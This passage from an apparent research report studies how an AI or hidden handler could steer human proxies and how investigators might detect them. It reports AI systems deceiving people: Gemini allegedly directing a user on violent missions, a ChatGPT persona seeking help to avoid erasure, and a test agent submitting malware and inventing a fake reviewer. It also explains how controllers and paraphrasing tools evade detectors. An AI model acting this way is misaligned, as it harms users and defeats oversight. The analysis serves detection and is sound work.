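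Such talk could do some harm if other agents pick it up. Xu and colleagues found 36 posts that used labels such as "meatbags" for humans and had received comments. On 11 of them, at least one comment used the same kind of label. This could be the start of a shared attitude, or just the usual tendency of language models to echo the text they are given. Xu and colleagues could not check whether the agent with the noisy fan was telling the truth, because they had only its posts and not the record of the commands it ran on its owner's computer.

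## Case reports: people sent on errands by an AI or by an unseen handler

Some cases are documented in court papers, archived messages or a laboratory's own logs, which give more to check than a post on Moltbook does. They involve people whom a chatbot won over, people who ran errands for pay, and a programmer whom an AI agent tried to fool. The programmer comes closest to being an insider, but could only approve changes to a piece of free software. The cases therefore show how an AI or a distant handler might get someone to do one job, which is much easier than keeping a minister's adviser in place for years.

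### The Gavalas lawsuit

In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. The claims about what Google's chatbot, Gemini, told Jonathan come from the family's complaint. The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* points out that the complaint quotes parts of the conversations but does not include full transcripts.

According to the complaint, Jonathan Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary things like shopping and travel. On 12 August he tried its voice mode and told Gemini it was "way too real". The next day Google gave Gemini a memory of past conversations, and within days he was paying $250 a month for the most capable version. Gemini then took on a persona he had not asked for. It called him its husband and told him he had been chosen to free it from captivity.

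Gemini also allegedly told Gavalas that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. Gavalas worked alongside his father every day, so if the allegation is accurate, Gemini was turning him against one of the people best placed to notice that something was wrong.

Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* dates the first errand to 29 September, when Gavalas went to a storage area near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot that would serve as Gemini's body. The complaint says that Gemini told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the vehicle, the records and any witnesses. He brought knives and tactical gear, but no truck came. Another mission targeted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges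 Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death*.

On 1 October, according to the complaint, Gemini sent him back to the storage centre, this time to collect a medical mannequin from a particular room. He tried to get in, but this mission also failed. At some point he had asked Gemini whether this was role-play, and it had answered no. He died by suicide on 2 October. His family alleges that Gemini encouraged him to kill himself by telling him that the two of them would then be together.

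Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A company representative also described the conversation as fantasy role-playing. The two sides' accounts are partly compatible, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and return to the story in the next. The complaint also says that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

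Google has asked the court to throw the case out, arguing that the claims are presented as complaints about design but are really about the chatbot's output (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). In a further filing in July, Google argued that words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI can't be a "hazard" of the kind that supports such a claim, and it also relied on the constitutional protection of free speech (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026). A ruling on the motion would not settle what Gemini did, because at this stage an American court generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would be enough to win.

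If the allegations are accurate, Gavalas was under tasked control. He knew he was following an AI, but anyone who met him at the storage centre would have assumed he was acting for himself. The control continued even after the truck failed to appear, since he drove back two days later.

The missions could not have achieved anything for Gemini or anyone else, because there was no truck to intercept. An AI with a practical goal would have sent him somewhere useful. The messages quoted in the complaint read more like a thriller that he and Gemini were writing together and neither of them stopped, though he could still have been a danger to people near the airport. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that AI was sending people on "real-world missions" (Fortune, 2026), but the lawsuit describes one such person.

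### Whose plan it was

In an earlier case, a British judge did consider a chatbot's part in a crime. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), the chatbot called the plan wise and assured him he could do it. Chail was later caught with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence.

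The judge accepted that the chatbot's encouragement had influenced Chail, but noted that he had intended to kill before those conversations, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*. The Gavalas complaint alleges that the chatbot supplied the plan, including the address. Only the Gavalas case would count as control in the sense used in this report, and no court has fully examined it.

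### How a relative noticed

Tyler Alterman describes a much milder case. Over about a week, a relative he calls Bob became convinced that a ChatGPT conversation had turned into a self-aware being named Nova that needed his help to survive. Bob was over 60, had a background in robotics and ran investigations for a living.

Nova reached other people through Bob. He introduced it to several friends and invited them to be sceptical, and it stayed in character with all of them. When he mentioned Alterman, Nova asked for a meeting, on the grounds that Alterman had worked with technology companies and might know people who could find it a more permanent home. It gave Bob talking points for the call, including that OpenAI could erase it at any time and that they should look for ways to preserve it elsewhere.

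Most of what Nova did resembles how human recruiters work. It chose a target because of his contacts and approached him through someone he trusted, with a request that sounded urgent. Nova may have been following a familiar plot, since stories about trapped AIs often include a search for allies, but that would not change the effect on Bob.

Alterman noticed because Bob kept calling and texting him about it, though at first he thought it was a joke. When Bob finally put Nova on speakerphone, Alterman realised that addressing it by name kept the character going, so he told it to drop the role and explain itself. ChatGPT did so in its usual neutral voice. When Bob said he was upset that Alterman might be destroying Nova, ChatGPT immediately resumed the role and sided with Bob.

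Seeing the chatbot change character on request finally persuaded Bob. Alterman asked it to play a dim-witted "Robert" and, in that role, to explain how it had fooled Bob. Bob later wrote that he was a bit embarrassed to have been taken in so completely.

The demonstration worked because ChatGPT would play any character. For the same reason, Nova's statement that it was only a persona is weak evidence, since ChatGPT produced it as readily as the earlier claim to be alive. A system trying to keep control of someone could refuse to change character, or warn them beforehand that a relative would try this trick. A more careful controller would also have told Bob to keep quiet, and the minister's adviser would be unlikely to phone relatives about a sentient AI.

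### Errands for pay

An AI agent can pay someone to do a task such as photographing a building through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. People list themselves as available for work, and the agent posts a job through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to use outside services. Krook and Help Net Security found jobs on the site that included attending meetings, delivering items, tasting food and surveying a high school in Haiti.

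In the site's early days, tens of thousands of people signed up to be hired, but very few AI agents were there to hire them. The site is therefore better evidence of people's willingness to take orders from an AI than of demand from AIs for human workers.

It is also hard to tell how much the agents decide for themselves. One post from February was a request, in an agent's voice, for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona. The agent may have written the post, but David presumably wanted either the Pepsi or the attention. Krook describes the users as coders and grifters, some looking for something funny to post. The site depends on cryptocurrency and discloses little about its operation or funding, and some users have called it a scam. Help Net Security asked the company to comment on Krook's paper but had received no reply by publication.

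Ordinary freelance sites may matter more for covert work than RentAHuman, where workers are at least told that an AI is hiring them. Krook points out that an agent with a user's login and card details can hire people through Fiverr or Upwork, where workers expect their customers to be human.

### Plans split into harmless errands

Krook is mainly concerned with crimes that an agent divides among several workers. One worker might photograph a building, another might collect a parcel, and a third might register a company. Each errand is legal, and only the agent has the full plan.

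In English law, an innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime without their knowledge. Krook illustrates this with an old case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder.

The same rule would protect a worker who innocently ran an errand for an AI. But there would be no guilty party in Saunders's place, because the law does not treat an AI as a person who can intend a crime.

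To see who could be held responsible, Krook goes through five scenarios:

- an agent that turns to crime while pursuing a lawful goal
- a user who deliberately gets an agent to commit a crime
- a user whom nobody can identify
- a group of users acting together
- a team of agents that hire one another as well as people

In each scenario, Krook considers the user, the AI, its developer and the hired worker, which gives 20 combinations.

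| Position under current law | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Clearly liable | 1 |
| Liable only with the necessary knowledge, intent or negligence | 10 |
| Not liable | 9 |

Liability is clear only for a user who deliberately sets out to commit a crime. The count of nine combinations without liability somewhat overstates the gap, because five of them involve the AI itself, which can't be prosecuted in any scenario. A gap still remains when an agent turns to crime unprompted, because neither the user nor the developer intended the crime, and the worker is liable only if they knew about it. Deliberately not asking questions might count as knowing.

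When the police can't trace the user, the worker may be the only person they can find. Krook expects this to create pressure to blame the worker. But the worker may also hold the best evidence, because the agent's messages could show what it was told to do and whether it followed those instructions.

Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable for widely known risks, so a prosecutor would not have to prove intent. This would give workers a reason to ask who is behind a job, though a competent controller would have a plausible answer ready. It would also place part of the liability on the people who know least about the plan.

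These crimes are hypothetical, and errands like photographing a bank use very little of what makes a human proxy valuable, because anyone can do them. A proxy is valuable for relationships such as a twenty-year friendship, which an AI agent can't get by hiring someone by the hour.

### An agent that invented a colleague

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to trick someone into using their authority on its behalf. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind some of the persuasion trials described earlier, was testing seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had left them connected to the internet and switched off their developers' misuse filters.

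AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

The most serious sequence involved myNetwork, a real program whose code is public. Anyone can propose a change to it on the code-sharing site GitHub, but its maintainer decides whether to accept. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the developer's email address used a domain the agent had also seen in the test network's records, so the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the program would help it complete the exercise. The agent opened an account under the name miraholt31 and proposed an update containing hidden malicious code.

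Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the update while looking for projects to improve his job prospects, and posted a warning. The agent insisted that he was wrong, edited the update to look harmless and claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing. It then invented a second person, Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. Posting from an account in her name, the agent said that she had reviewed the update herself, found it clean and wanted the maintainer to accept it.

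Demir thought both of them were people. He told Reuters that their arguments made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly (Carrier Management, 2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot for a second opinion and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the update "for security reasons" and confirmed that it contained malware.

If the maintainer had accepted it, they would have become an unknowing proxy. Users would have installed the update because a person they trusted had approved it, without knowing that an AI was behind it. The agent needed the maintainer, as a controller would need the adviser, because the decision belonged to a person.

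The agent's method was also a crude version of social proof, one of the principles Burkett recommends to case officers. Inventing two people was enough to make a fairly expert critic doubt himself, even though he was right.

Demir could run the code and see what it did, an advantage the minister's other staff would lack. Nobody can test a bank rescue in an isolated environment first, so a dispute over the adviser's recommendation would depend much more on who seemed credible and how many people agreed with them.

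Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had not told it not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agents to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI does not think this fully explains the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated its surroundings as real and sometimes as part of the test, so it is unclear whether it understood that it was lying to real people. Digital Health Insights reports that the agent stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

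### Strangers whom states recruit online

Human handlers already use messaging apps to get strangers to commit serious crimes. In July 2025 a judge in London sentenced Dylan Earl, a 21-year-old, to 17 years in prison for organising an arson attack on a warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. He had dealt over Telegram with an account linked to Wagner, a Russian mercenary group, and never met whoever ran the account. Although the account was called Privet Bot, nothing in the case suggested that a program was writing the messages. An associate helped Earl find other men, who set the fire for money.

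The crew was undisciplined. They acted before the handler had given final approval, and the handler told Earl he would not get the full fee. One of them livestreamed the attack. The messages on their phones gave prosecutors a detailed record of the plan.

A ring in Poland started its recruits on smaller jobs. Recruiters found people through Telegram and paid them a few dollars to put up a poster or spray graffiti, then several hundred to install a hidden camera. Each job made the next seem less of a step, much like the telephone directory in Burkett's account of recruitment. Members of the ring watched transport routes used to send aid to Ukraine, and a court in Lublin convicted 14 of them in December 2023. Ukraine's security service has reported detaining hundreds of people, many of them teenagers, whom Russian handlers recruited online.

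An AI could probably do most of what these handlers did, since the work consisted of sending messages and small payments. The recruits did not need to be friends with the handler or have proof of who was writing.

The results are less encouraging for a controller that wants to stay hidden. Recruits like these are cheap partly because the handler is willing to lose them. Their monthly risk of exposure, p in the earlier formula, is high. That risk may be acceptable for setting one fire, but it would make them useless for influencing a finance ministry over several years. Recruiting a careful adviser for that would cost far more than the price of a hidden camera.

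### Rates, causes and the cases nobody noticed

Only the AISI incident has a count of the times nothing happened. There is no such count for Gavalas or Bob. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This rate is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave elsewhere, because the conditions were unusually permissive and the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single effort.

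Causes are just as hard to establish. Gavalas was going through a divorce when he began talking to Gemini, and his lawyer says he had no history of mental illness, but neither shows what he would have done without a chatbot. As with other reports of delusion, there is no comparison group, and the lawsuit concerns only one death.

The cases are also a skewed sample, because it includes only those that came to light. Bob told his relatives, Earl's crew filmed their own crime, and Demir happened to be looking for a project to work on. Five known cases would suggest 10 in all if half come to light, but 500 if only 1% do. Nobody knows the actual share, and it is probably lowest for cases involving a discreet adviser.

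AISI noticed its own incident only because a security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then the agents had been acting on the open internet for up to three days. Digital Health Insights reports that the institute is now searching about 40,000 earlier test runs for similar behaviour that went unnoticed, which is possible because it kept the records.

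## Statistical detection: signs in words and decisions

Anyone who searches thousands of people for a handful of proxies will mostly find innocent people, even with a good test. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, of whom 10 are proxies, and a test catches 80% of proxies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 8 proxies and about 100 innocent people, so a flagged person has only about a 7% chance of being a proxy. In general, that chance is

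b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·a)

where b is the base rate (0.1% here), c is the share of proxies that the test catches and a is the false alarm rate. When proxies are this rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more proxies. Catching all 10 would raise the chance to only 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 44%.

A second test of the same quality, given only to the people whom the first one flagged, would leave about 6 proxies and 1 innocent person. About four proxies would escape detection, but the remaining seven people would be few enough for an investigator to examine closely. This works only if the two tests' errors are independent, so that an innocent person who fails the first is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second.

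### Why independent tests are hard to find

Some detectors of AI-written text make almost independent mistakes on human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a comparison of two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when capable language models did not yet exist, so every flag was a mistake. The detectors had 5,278 flagged pages in common, and chance alone would have produced about 5,422. On AI-written text, however, their correct detections overlapped more than chance would predict, so a proxy who evaded one detector would be more likely to evade the other.

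A shared weakness can remove this independence. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged 91 English essays by non-native speakers and wrongly flagged 61% of them on average. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most, but they did so in 18. Those detectors are now out of date, but newer ones can also share a bias. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on summaries of recent research articles. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology summaries and 2% of the chemistry summaries, and GPTZero flagged 15% and 1%. Some theologians may have used AI, but both detectors also tended to give higher scores to summaries with long and academic words.

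In a search for proxies, ordinary AI use is the most important cause of false alarms that different detectors share. At the rate Gallup found, a flawless detector of daily AI use would flag about 1,500 of the 10,000 staff, nearly all of them innocent. A second flawless detector of daily AI use would flag the same people, so requiring both to agree would not reduce the false alarms.

### How well detectors recognise AI text

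Detectors have become very good at recognising text that an AI wrote in full. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave general-purpose AI models a text and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, as did Pangram 4.1. Gemini wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none.

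Detectors can do much worse under other conditions. According to *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one freely available detector flagged 81% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated. The false-alarm rate also depends on which verdicts are counted. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms on university application essays from before ChatGPT, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers included less certain verdicts and verdicts of "mixed" authorship. An investigator looking for an adviser who takes only some of their words from an AI would want to include those verdicts.

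Light editing by an AI also sets detectors off. When Karr and colleagues had an AI improve the prose of 642 published summaries, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 48%, respectively. An adviser who wrote a memo and had a chatbot tidy it could therefore look much like one who had the chatbot write it.

Rewording makes AI text harder to detect. Karr and colleagues also ran the AI's versions through Undetectable AI, a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4% of them. The researchers did not check whether the rewriting had preserved the meaning. A human proxy could do this more carefully by putting the AI's advice in their own words.

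### Looking for an AI's ideas

Paraphrasing changes the words but may leave the AI's ideas in place. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reduces a document to an outline of its points and judges the outline. To test it, 17 computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-written stories, without seeing the originals. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 8% of their stories, while IdeaLens flagged 68%. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 detected the AI's ideas in stories of this kind 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon, another leading model, did so only 30% of the time.

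This makes paraphrasing a less reliable way to hide the source of a long memo. But the storytellers followed a complete plan, which gave the detectors many points to judge. If an AI tells the minister's adviser only that the bank should be rescued, and the adviser works out the arguments alone, almost all of the memo's ideas will be the adviser's.

False alarms are also a problem. IdeaLens wrongly flagged 0.6% of human documents in standard tests. At that rate, if everyone in the organisation of 10,000 submitted one memo, about 60 people would be wrongly flagged. If everyone submitted a memo every week, many more would eventually have one wrongly flagged.

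### What readers notice

Most people are poor at recognising AI text unaided. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments with 4,600 participants, who were right 50% to 52% of the time when guessing would have given 50%. In other research, training raised accuracy to only about 55%.

People who regularly use chatbots for writing are much better at spotting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked five such people to judge 300 articles, half of them by AI models from 2024. The majority verdict was wrong on only one article, and machine paraphrasing did not fool the group. Individual readers were less reliable. One missed about 40% of the AI articles, and another wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones. Four people without this experience wrongly flagged about half the human articles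 and were fairly confident in their answers.

It is harder to tell an AI from a person by reading a conversation than by taking part in it. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 109 students read transcripts of conversations with either a person or an AI. They were right 48.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The people who had held the conversations, and could choose their own questions, were right 64.8% of the time. The students judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 78% of its transcripts, but real people in only 58% of theirs.

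The two groups came from different populations, so the ability to ask questions may not explain the whole difference. The models were also weaker than today's. Still, an investigator with only the minutes of the adviser's meetings would have the same disadvantage as the students, and minutes usually leave out most of the wording.

### Chatbot words in speech and parliaments

Words that chatbots favour have also spread into ordinary speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), which draws on more than a million hours of recordings, reports that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" became abruptly more common in spontaneous speech after ChatGPT's release. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a more moderate change, limited to some of the words, and raises the possibility that chatbots amplified an existing trend.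 People also tend to adopt the vocabulary of a machine they are talking to, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). An adviser who says "delve" in a meeting may have picked it up from a chatbot months ago, or from a colleague who did.

In Britain's parliament, one Labour MP's team plays "ChatGPT Bingo", listening for phrases such as "I rise to speak". PoliticsHome counted that phrase 227 times in the first eight months of 2023, 131 times in the same months of 2024, and 601 times in 2025 up to the time of its article. The fall from 2023 to 2024 shows that the count also changes for reasons other than AI use.

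Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*. Their detector gives each word and pair of words a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it is more typical of AI or human text, and adds up the weights. They ran it on written statements to the British parliament and on motions by members of the Swedish parliament.

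| Texts flagged | Before ChatGPT | Latest period, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British statements, judged as a whole | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| British statements with at least one flagged paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions, judged as a whole | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| Swedish motions with at least one flagged paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

Flags from before ChatGPT are almost certainly false alarms, so the increases are good evidence that AI use has grown. A flag is weaker evidence about any particular text. If the old error rate still applies, roughly one in seven British statements with a flagged paragraph could be a false alarm. Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts for chatbot names and related terms and found no disclosures of AI use.

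### What a flagged memo would prove

Even a correct flag shows only that an AI supplied words or ideas, not who asked for them or whether the person agreed with them. In August 2026, Pangram classified a Wall Street Journal opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-written. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and the editor of the paper's opinion pages insisted that the piece expressed Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. IdeaLens also classified the ideas as an AI's, but Rajendhran and colleagues point out that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece. Druckenmiller could have held the opinion for years and asked a chatbot to argue for it.

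Some models can also identify which company's AI wrote a text. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 35% of texts by models from eight other companies. It attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic. If the minister's department provided only Microsoft's Copilot, a memo that appeared to come from Claude might be worth asking about. But the adviser may prefer Claude, and a controller could use the same commercial model that millions of people use.

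### Chess and the engine's best move

Decisions could reveal a proxy who takes an AI's hints but writes every word alone. Chess investigators have long looked for hidden machine help in players' moves. Unlike investigators elsewhere, they can compare each decision with the one a chess engine rates best.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international chess master, designed a widely used screening test for cheating. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, his outline of the method, explains that the test counts how often a player chose the chess engine's move and measures how much worse the player's other moves were. It converts the result into an index on which honest players of any given rating (a measure of playing strength) should average 50, with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 5. A score of 65 is an amber alert, 70 is orange and 75 is red.

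If honest players' scores follow a bell curve, about 1 in 740 will reach 65, 1 in 32,000 will reach 70 and 1 in 3.5 million will reach 75. Among 10,000 honest players, 13 or 14 would therefore reach 65 and trigger an amber alert. Screening does not produce a formal verdict. Regan (2025) points out in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* that FIDE, the international chess federation, recognises a separate "full test" for the next stage.

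The best-known dispute began in 2022, when the world chess champion, Magnus Carlsen, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann. *Chess cheating* (Price, 2022) reports that Carlsen resigned on the second move when they next met, and later confirmed that he suspected Niemann of cheating. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human* (2022), Carlsen alleged that Niemann, then 19, had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted.

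ChessBase reported that Regan had analysed all of Niemann's games from the previous two years, including online games, and found no reason to suspect him. In *Chess.com-rapport over Hans Niemann*, the playing site Chess.com concluded that Niemann had probably cheated online much more than his public statements suggested, but it found no concrete statistical evidence that he had cheated in person, against Carlsen or anyone else. The two analyses agree about in-person games but differ about online ones, which may be partly because Regan only covered two years.

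The report also estimates that fewer than 0.14% of Chess.com's players ever cheat. This rare estimate of a real base rate is close to the 0.1% in the example of 10,000 staff, but it may be too low. According to Keren, the site has about 200 million members and closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. At that rate, closures would reach 0.14% of the membership in about three months, though some cheats probably open several accounts.

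Another dispute shows how easily an impressive run can mislead people. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik argued that a winning streak by the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura was too improbable. Three researchers calculated a 99.6% probability that Nakamura had not cheated, according to Chicago Booth. Jeffrey Rosenthal explains in the University of Toronto's *Statistical scientist Jeffrey Rosenthal wades into the chess scandal that's making headlines* that the opponents were measurably weaker than Nakamura. People also play about a million online games a day, so a one-in-a-million game should turn up daily. Similarly, if 10,000 office staff answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 10 would get every answer right.

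### Why rare guidance is hard to see

A simple formula shows why a proxy who takes only occasional advice is so hard to detect. Suppose an investigator scores each of the adviser's decisions by how closely it matches what an AI would have chosen, compared with what is normal for such an adviser. Over n independent decisions, luck typically moves the total by about √n standard deviations. If an AI guides a share f of the decisions, and each guided decision raises the score by d standard deviations, guidance adds f·n·d to the total. Dividing this by √n gives the strength of the signal compared with luck:

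f·d·√n

The table takes d as 0.5. A signal of 3 would match Regan's amber alert.

| Share of decisions guided | Signal after 400 decisions | Decisions needed for a signal of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 36 |
| Half | 5 | 144 |
| One in 10 | 1 | 3,600 |
| One in 100 | 0.1 | 360,000 |

A signal of 10 would be unmistakable. About one innocent person in six, or about 1,600 people in the organisation, would reach a signal of 1 by chance. An adviser who takes guidance on one decision in ten could not be told apart from them. If the adviser takes guidance half as often, the investigator needs four times as many decisions to detect it.

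Four hints in a 40-move chess game also make f one in ten. In Keren's simulations, four well-timed hints raised White's average score from about 0.51 to 0.91. If d were 0.5, the moves from ten such games would give a signal of only 1, even though White would score about nine points out of ten.

Results can therefore reveal a cheat sooner than individual moves can. At Keren's estimate of 0.63 for a human player given one well-timed hint, the results would reach a signal of 3 within about 160 games if the player's own strength stayed the same. However, a talented, fast-improving young player could produce the same results without cheating. The test would also be hard to apply to advisers, since no adviser handles 160 comparable bank failures.

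An investigator could do better by examining only the decisions that mattered. If the AI guided 40 of the adviser's 400 decisions and the investigator knew which 40, the signal would be about 3.2 instead of 1. Chess investigators can use an engine to find critical positions, but in a ministry, hindsight makes some decisions look more important than they seemed at the time. An investigator who tried many selections would also eventually find one that looked suspicious by chance.

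### Decisions without a best move

There is no engine to score decisions in a banking crisis, and no ratings show how often an honest adviser should choose well, so an investigator would need some other standard of comparison.

Investigators could give several popular AI models the papers that the adviser had and see how often the adviser agrees with them. As with mutual information, agreement may only mean that the adviser and the models drew the obvious conclusion from the same papers. The models' answers also depend on the wording of the question and on any hidden instructions. An AI pursuing its own ends might give the adviser very different advice from what the same model would tell an investigator.

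The adviser could also be compared with colleagues who saw the same papers, though the adviser's job may be to notice what they miss. The adviser's own record from before chatbots became common might be a better comparison. Regan calibrated his screening of fast games on in-person events from 2019, and Suvanto and colleagues trained their detector on older parliamentary texts. A sudden change in the adviser's judgement would be worth investigating, although a new minister or a banking crisis could also cause one.

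If investigators suspect a particular aim, they can look for decisions that serve it. For example, they could check whether the adviser favours the bank's largest creditor more often than colleagues do in similar cases. This method, which resembles an ordinary corruption inquiry, could reveal steering that a comparison with good advice would miss. It would not show whether the creditor had influenced the adviser through an AI, a bribe or ordinary persuasion.

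With no confirmed proxies to study, nobody can measure d for any of these methods or say how many proxies they would catch. Investigators could at least estimate the false alarm rate by trying a method on decisions from before 2022.

### Hidden controllers on Idena

Several proxies under one controller may be easier to find than one, because they may act alike. Something similar happened on Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give every person one account, one vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. Software of the time could not solve the puzzles, and holding the sessions simultaneously made it hard for one person to keep more than two or three accounts.

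The puzzles kept bots out, but people could still rent out their identities. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes operators who paid people to solve the puzzles and kept the secret keys that controlled the accounts. Some participants did not know the keys existed. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%.

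Payment records revealed the operators. Groups of accounts sent their rewards to the same wallet at the same moment, and the money did not come back to them on the network. In March 2021, Idena let members openly assign their accounts to a pool without handing over their keys, but all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts still showed signs that someone else had the members' keys. Transfers between pools showed that some shared an operator, so the 31 pools had 23 operators between them.

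The transactions alone could not prove that these people were puppets, because members who understood the system and chose to share the work would have produced the same pattern. Ohlhaver and colleagues relied partly on private messages and partly on the lack of advertisements from operators and complaints from customers. They would have expected some of both with so many accounts in other people's hands.

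Nikulin founded Idena, so he had unusual access but also a stake in its reputation. The operators were human and were renting accounts, not trusted positions. They had little reason to hide, because Idena did not penalise them at first. Ohlhaver and colleagues expect operators to disguise their transactions once exposure would harm them. A controller with five government advisers would have reason to hide from the start, and the advisers' conversations would not appear in a public ledger.

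### When innocent people act alike

Combining evidence from several people can strengthen a faint signal. If one controller guides m proxies towards the same aim, and an investigator adds up their scores, the signal becomes

f·d·√(n·m)

Ten advisers who each had a signal of 1 would together have a signal of about 3.2. But the investigator would have to know which ten to combine. Comparing everyone in an organisation of 10,000 with everyone else means checking about 50 million pairs. If the comparison wrongly flagged one pair in a thousand, it would produce about 50,000 false alarms, while the ten proxies would form only 45 pairs.

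Popular AI tools add to the problem because unconnected people consult the same ones. Desai and colleagues cite several studies that found AI writing becoming more uniform. Two officials in different ministries might ask the same chatbot about the failing bank on the same morning, then make the same arguments in the same order, even if they have never met and nobody has tried to coordinate them.

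An investigator could check for this by asking popular chatbots the same question. If the chatbots readily produce the officials' arguments, the resemblance means little. It would be more suspicious if both officials raised an obscure objection that none of the chatbots produced, especially if it relied on information that neither should have had. Even then, both might have heard it from a mutual friend.

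The check would fail if the controller had altered a popular chatbot. If the chatbot began to favour one of the bank's creditors, its users would all lean slightly towards that creditor, and it would readily reproduce their arguments for the investigator. No small group would stand out, because the colleagues used for comparison would be leaning too. To see the shift, the investigator would need to compare the users' decisions with those of people who used a different chatbot or none, or with decisions made before the change.

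## Detection through questioning, acquaintance and workplace rules

An adviser may make too few important decisions for statistics to help much. But a minister who has known the adviser for twenty years and sees them most days could ask whether they take orders from an AI. How much asking would help depends partly on how well people can tell when someone is lying.

### How well people spot lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to believe what they heard, so they recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. They also mistook 39% of true statements for lies, which means a lie was only about 1.2 times as likely as a true statement to arouse suspicion. The minister's hunch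 that the adviser is lying is therefore very weak evidence.

Listening helped more than watching. Judges who saw silent video did no better than chance, and worse than people who only read a transcript. Science News' *Lie defectives*, which covers a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, reports that experienced judges were no more accurate than inexperienced ones, and that the best individual scores were no higher than lucky guessing would produce.

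Bond and DePaulo left out studies of people who already knew each other, so their figures don't show how well a friend of twenty years would judge. In some experiments, though, judges had seen or heard the speaker beforehand, and they were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who had not. Across the studies, people were also somewhat more likely to believe a speaker they had met before. The minister would know much better than these judges how the adviser normally talks, but would probably also have a much stronger wish to trust them.

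### Questions that make lying harder

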